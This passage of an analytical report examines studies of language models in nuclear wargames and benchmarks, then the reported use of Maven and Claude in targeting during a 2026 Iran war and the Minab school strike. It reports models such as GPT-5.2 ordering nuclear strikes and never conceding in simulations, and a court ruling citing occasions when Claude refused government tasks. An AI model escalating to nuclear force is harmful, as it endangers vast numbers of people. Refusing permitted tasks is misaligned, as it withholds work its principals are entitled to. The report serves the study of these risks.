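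GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a limit and won six of eight with one. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated them.

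A safety test without a deadline would have missed this. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines from those without, including a threat to the regime's survival and fear of a first strike, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time and plot. He suspects that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but still willing to do so, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI, its developer, can prove this.

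No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions. Payne finds this alarming. The design of the games may partly explain the lack of concessions, because every game ended with a winner and territory helped to decide who won. Some scenarios also described a player's opportunity as one that might not come again. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them "unpredictable". When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was partly repeating its instructions, so it is hard to know how much of the "madman" Payne describes came from the model.

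### Asking for one recommendation

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues described a situation, named a real country and asked models what it should do, instead of having them play a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, one of the Thunderforge contractors. Eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

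Half of the 151 scenarios were about escalation. In these, the model had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Individual models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, compared with the 40 percent expected from random choice. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

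Answers were the same in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Even a slight tendency to recommend nuclear options can produce such mixed results. If a model gives a nuclear answer to a question one time in ten, five runs will produce a mixture about 41 percent of the time. An official who asked only once would usually get the non-nuclear answer and might never learn that the model sometimes gives a nuclear one.

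Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Behaviour in a crisis did not predict behaviour elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the others.

The country seeking advice affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 percent when North Korea sought advice and 10 percent when the United States did. This difference may reflect actual policy rather than bias, because some countries rely more on early nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers significantly for three of the eight models, by 4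 to 8 percentage points. Additional sentences can therefore make a model more likely to favor force, as Elbaum and Panter's could make one less likely to, though the effect here was much smaller.

The answer options also affected the results. When the researchers repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 arms-control answers, the model proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original options had not allowed. Some of the apparent refusals to cooperate may therefore have occurred because the models could only choose yes or no.

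### Playing a leader and advising one

Both of the most recent studies tested GPT-5.2. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 64 percent of Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Because both studies used a model with the same name, the difference probably comes mostly from the task.

Repetition partly explains why nuclear use is more common in simulated games than in answers to single questions. A player that had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about a quarter of 15-turn games. The rest of the difference may come from the deadlines, an opponent who was also escalating, and the aim of winning. Payne suggests that the models crossed the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack the fear that restrains people. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2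 hardly ever recommends nuclear use when it answers a single question, though it is no more afraid then.

A model may also respond as if the exercise were fiction. Its training text includes novels and Cold War strategy as well as history, and a conflict between nations named Red and Pink looks unrealistic. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by stating in the prompts that the consequences were real and not mentioning a simulation. In one variation, Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, and found no significant change. That is mildly reassuring about two old models, but it does not show whether they were responding as if to a real crisis. A model might use nuclear weapons more freely in an apparent game than it would recommend in a real crisis, or be more careful than usual in an apparent safety test. Human players also know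 that they are in a game, so this problem alone does not make simulations useless.

Elbaum and Panter describe a more realistic use of a language model than running a country. In their example, an officer at the American headquarters in Europe enters data about Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer can ignore the answer, ask again or combine it with other advice. But he may be short of time and inclined to trust the program, and the options it lists may influence what he considers. Jensen and colleagues fear that a nuclear threat may come to seem ordinary if it regularly appears among those options.

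None of these studies measured what people do with a model's advice. To test whether such advice makes leaders use more force, researchers would need to compare two similar groups of officials, only one of them advised by a model. The same kind of comparison could test for a moral buffer. The simulations show that some models readily escalate under some instructions, which is a reason for caution, but they do not show that governments using these models would fight more.

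### What governments have promised

Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". By 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These were the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea.

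Such statements are weaker than laws or treaties with inspections. One government would have difficulty checking whether another was keeping its promise, because it could not easily see what software the other's officers consulted. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to require human oversight of American decisions about nuclear strategy, and Rivera and colleagues cite the bill as a sign of growing concern.

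A government could also keep the promise and still rely heavily on a model, since a person can make the final decision after reading a summary and a list of options that the model wrote. The American officers who dismissed the false alarm of November 1979 had separate reports from their screens, radars and satellites. If a language model had combined all three into one paragraph, people would still have made the decision, but they might not have noticed that the sources disagreed.

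## AI targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the American military used AI more in this war than in any before it. The two programs that drew the most attention were Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's language model, Claude.

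### What is known about Maven and Claude

Central Command, which ran the American campaign, has said it uses AI tools to speed up its work. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said they "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" (TechFinitive, *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*). The command had not named the tools when Katrina Manson discussed them with Hendrix in April. But Cooper's predecessor, General Michael Kurilla, said the command had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets a day, and that Cooper was using it against Iran. In a Palantir video in March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated Maven and said the whole department had it.

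The evidence for Claude's part in the war comes mainly from unnamed sources. Manson said her own reporting showed that the command was using Maven with both computer vision and Claude. Other reporters have found the same, but they disagree about what Claude did. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, for the news site Semafor, that Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. Lyngaas's sources said tools like Claude went through the data to flag potential targets for commanders. The Decoder, relying on earlier reports, says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

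A summary affects what an officer believes about a building he is already considering, while a suggestion affects which buildings he considers. The claim about the first day is also hard to reconcile with Albergotti's account, in which the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases came from lists that intelligence staff had compiled over decades. Manson herself warned that the first day's thousand strikes were not necessarily the result of AI.

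### Five thousand targets a day

Manson's best-known figures are for how many targets Maven can process. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says the system could process about 1,000 a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The White House's count of targets actually struck works out at about 340 a day, far below that capacity, and even the first day's total was only about 1,000.

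The higher capacity still matters to the people who have to check the results. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each target, 1,000 targets take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 targets take 833 hours, or about 104 shifts. A headquarters that received 5,000 targets but had only 21 reviewers working one shift each would have to cut the time for each target to about two minutes. Ten minutes is only an assumption, and a lawyer weighing the danger to people on a crowded street might need much longer.

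According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure measures the pace of the campaign. It would equal the time spent on each target only if one person made every decision, one after another, without sleeping. Twenty teams working at the same time would have almost half an hour per target, and staff could have examined many of the fixed sites before the war.

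Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who at first distrusted the software but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. His experience resembles that of B., the Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name, but it is a single account, and GZERO Media does not place it in the Iran war. His trust may have been reasonable if most of the targets he checked at first were correct, but it would still have left him badly placed to notice an incorrect one.

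### The school at Minab

Around 10:45 on the first morning, about an hour after the bombing began, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school had once been inside the base's perimeter but that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

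The reported death tolls differ. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations put the toll at at least 175, while Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed the numbers. The Minab prosecutor later counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to *Do not forget Minab* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. These two later counts agree closely, and in both, most of the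 dead were children.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the school strike. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran does not have. By 5 March, an initial military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

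Within days, people suspected that AI had played a part. The press had recently reported that the military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the Pentagon was quarrelling publicly with Claude's developer, Anthropic. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the use of AI in the Iran strikes. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had been involved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Prospect, a British magazine, stated as fact that the military had used Anthropic's tools to identify the school as a target.

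Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, instead blamed human error in the intelligence work. In their account, the compound had probably been on Central Command's target list for a long time. Analysts had missed the changes visible from space, and had either missed public information about the school or not entered it in the database. An internet search might have revealed the mistake. Staff normally recheck such targets in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

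Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry gave Bloomberg a more complicated account, in which the strike resulted from many smaller failures. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven along with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

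The officials also blamed haste. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have found the error.

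Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies.

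Albergotti's and Bloomberg's sources agree that people were responsible for the outdated record. Bloomberg's sources add that some staff relied on a program to catch the mistake, which is a form of automation bias. Both sets of sources are anonymous, but Bloomberg's had worked on the inquiry, so its account of the findings is probably more reliable.

### Findings without a published report

In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. It said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, and that the mission's report is not binding. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence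 errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes a White House spokeswoman's response that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

The Pentagon has released no findings of its own. Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the congressional elections, though the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The House's draft defence bill would require the department to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. In November, the Lebanese news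 site Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, said Central Command had still not published the report.

### If the software was not at fault

Even if Palantir is right and Maven did exactly what its designers intended, the school would still have been on the list because the record was wrong, and the same error could have put it on a typed list. According to an essay reposted by the Dutch group Palestina Komitee, "A chatbot did not kill those children," and the blame lies with the people who failed to update the database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

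The second part of this claim is harder to establish. The strike on the school came about an hour into the war, so the speed of the later bombing cannot have caused it. The time that mattered was planning time, which the White House had cut short. Maven helped staff prepare a very long list of targets in the time they had left. Without Maven, they might have planned fewer strikes, asked for a delay, or prepared the same list with even less checking. Only the first two could have saved the school, and a shorter list might still have included it, because the Revolutionary Guards' navy was one of the command's highest priorities.

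The record had also been wrong for years before there was any pressure to work quickly. The analyst's note dates from 2019, and a slower process failed to connect it to the target file in almost seven years. This supports Albergotti's argument that better software could have prevented the disaster. A program that searched both databases, or compared the 2018 image with one from 2012, might have flagged the error. Palantir's new function seems to do something similar. But if staff already expected Maven to make such checks when it did not, they may check even less now that it does.

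Speed also makes it harder to learn from a mistake. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. If the command had spread the first thousand strikes over ten days instead of one, it would have had more time to stop and look for other old records before launching most of them.

Each party involved at Minab could blame someone else. The analyst had written a note, the database staff had not seen it, the targeting staff expected Maven to find such problems, and Palantir said the data were not its responsibility. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for any AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The law does not require an investigator to find one person who made the whole mistake. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, argues that a gross failure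 to verify a target can be evidence of the recklessness needed to prove a war crime. So far, accountability is missing more because a report has not been published than because the program cannot be understood.

### What it means for humans to decide

Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Cooper likewise said that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot and when. The accounts of Minab don't contradict either statement. Under the command's normal process, analysts, lawyers and commanders review targets, and a person can approve a strike on a school if all the information he has describes it as a naval base.

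A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate. At a hearing on 16 September, critics told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Congress would need records of how reviewers handled each target to find out whether the critics are right.

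The article in War on the Rocks accepts that the old forms of review cannot keep up and proposes giving some of the checking to AI. A second program would list legal, ethical and political objections to each proposed target for a commander to consider. This could have helped at Minab if the program had had access to the analyst's note, but a search of only the main database would have returned the same wrong entry. The article also concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saved.

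### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is partly about human judgement too. In February the company refused Hegseth's demand to remove restrictions on Claude's use. According to CNBC, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted that it not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

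The restriction on autonomous weapons, as CNBC describes it, would not have stopped the reported use of Claude in Iran, because people approved the strikes. The military kept using the model there after the talks collapsed. Anthropic was objecting to weapons that no human controls. Winning that argument would not resolve the worry about Maven, which is that a human may approve its output without really examining it.

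Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would make the company useless to much of the defence industry. The department argues that a supplier should not be able to stop it from doing something lawful. Anthropic's restriction makes more sense if one thinks the law is too vague. The law is vague on human judgement, because commanders are responsible for their decisions but no rule sets how closely they must examine a program's output.

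In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using the company's products. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority relied on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude through training and updates, and on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. Anthropic later resolved those problems.

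The company asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case. The full court's ruling may decide whether the government can exclude a company over such restrictions, but it is unlikely to settle how much attention a person must give to a target.

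In the same interview, Michael was asked whether the Pentagon was still using Claude. He said it was not using the model for "war activities". If that is true, either the military had stopped using Claude for targeting by late November, or it did not count its remaining uses as war activities. Removing Claude would not fix the problem exposed at Minab, because another language model could summarise the same outdated record.

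### Pace, expansion and the decision to attack

There is reasonable evidence that AI made targeting faster. Central Command says that steps which once took hours or days now sometimes take seconds, and the officials who described the Minab inquiry said much the same about preparing target lists. Kurilla said that in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s, the difficulty of gathering and analysing data to find targets had partly limited the pace of American operations, and that data analysis and then AI had allowed many more strikes. His account as a commander supports the idea that a larger supply of targets leads to more force, although he was also praising a system he had helped to build.

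There is no evidence that AI influenced the decision to go to war. None of these accounts describes an official asking a language model whether to attack, or the president changing his mind because of what Maven could do. AI could have influenced the decision indirectly, because planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the president might have found war more attractive if he believed the military could hit 1,000 targets in a day. To show that this happened, historians would need minutes or testimony from the meetings where he decided.

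According to Lyngaas, the targeting system Kurilla helped to build was already in use in the 2025 American attack on Iran, which he oversaw, but that attack hit only three nuclear sites. Having the means to strike a thousand targets evidently did not make a president use them, and something else had changed by February 2026. If anyone did expect speed to bring a quick victory, they were wrong. Iran hit American bases, including the air command centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, and Lebanon 24's summary describes a nine-month war, much of it a stalemate.

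It is also unclear why the war expanded. The White House's list shows that the United States attacked industry as well as missile sites and headquarters, but not whether officials chose industry as a category and then asked for targets, or added it because the software had already found them. Knowing when each target entered the list, and who or what proposed it, would help answer this. After the first day, American forces struck an average of about 320 targets a day, less than a third of the capacity Kurilla described and far below Manson's 5,000. So a shortage of processed targets probably did not limit the bombing for most of those five weeks.
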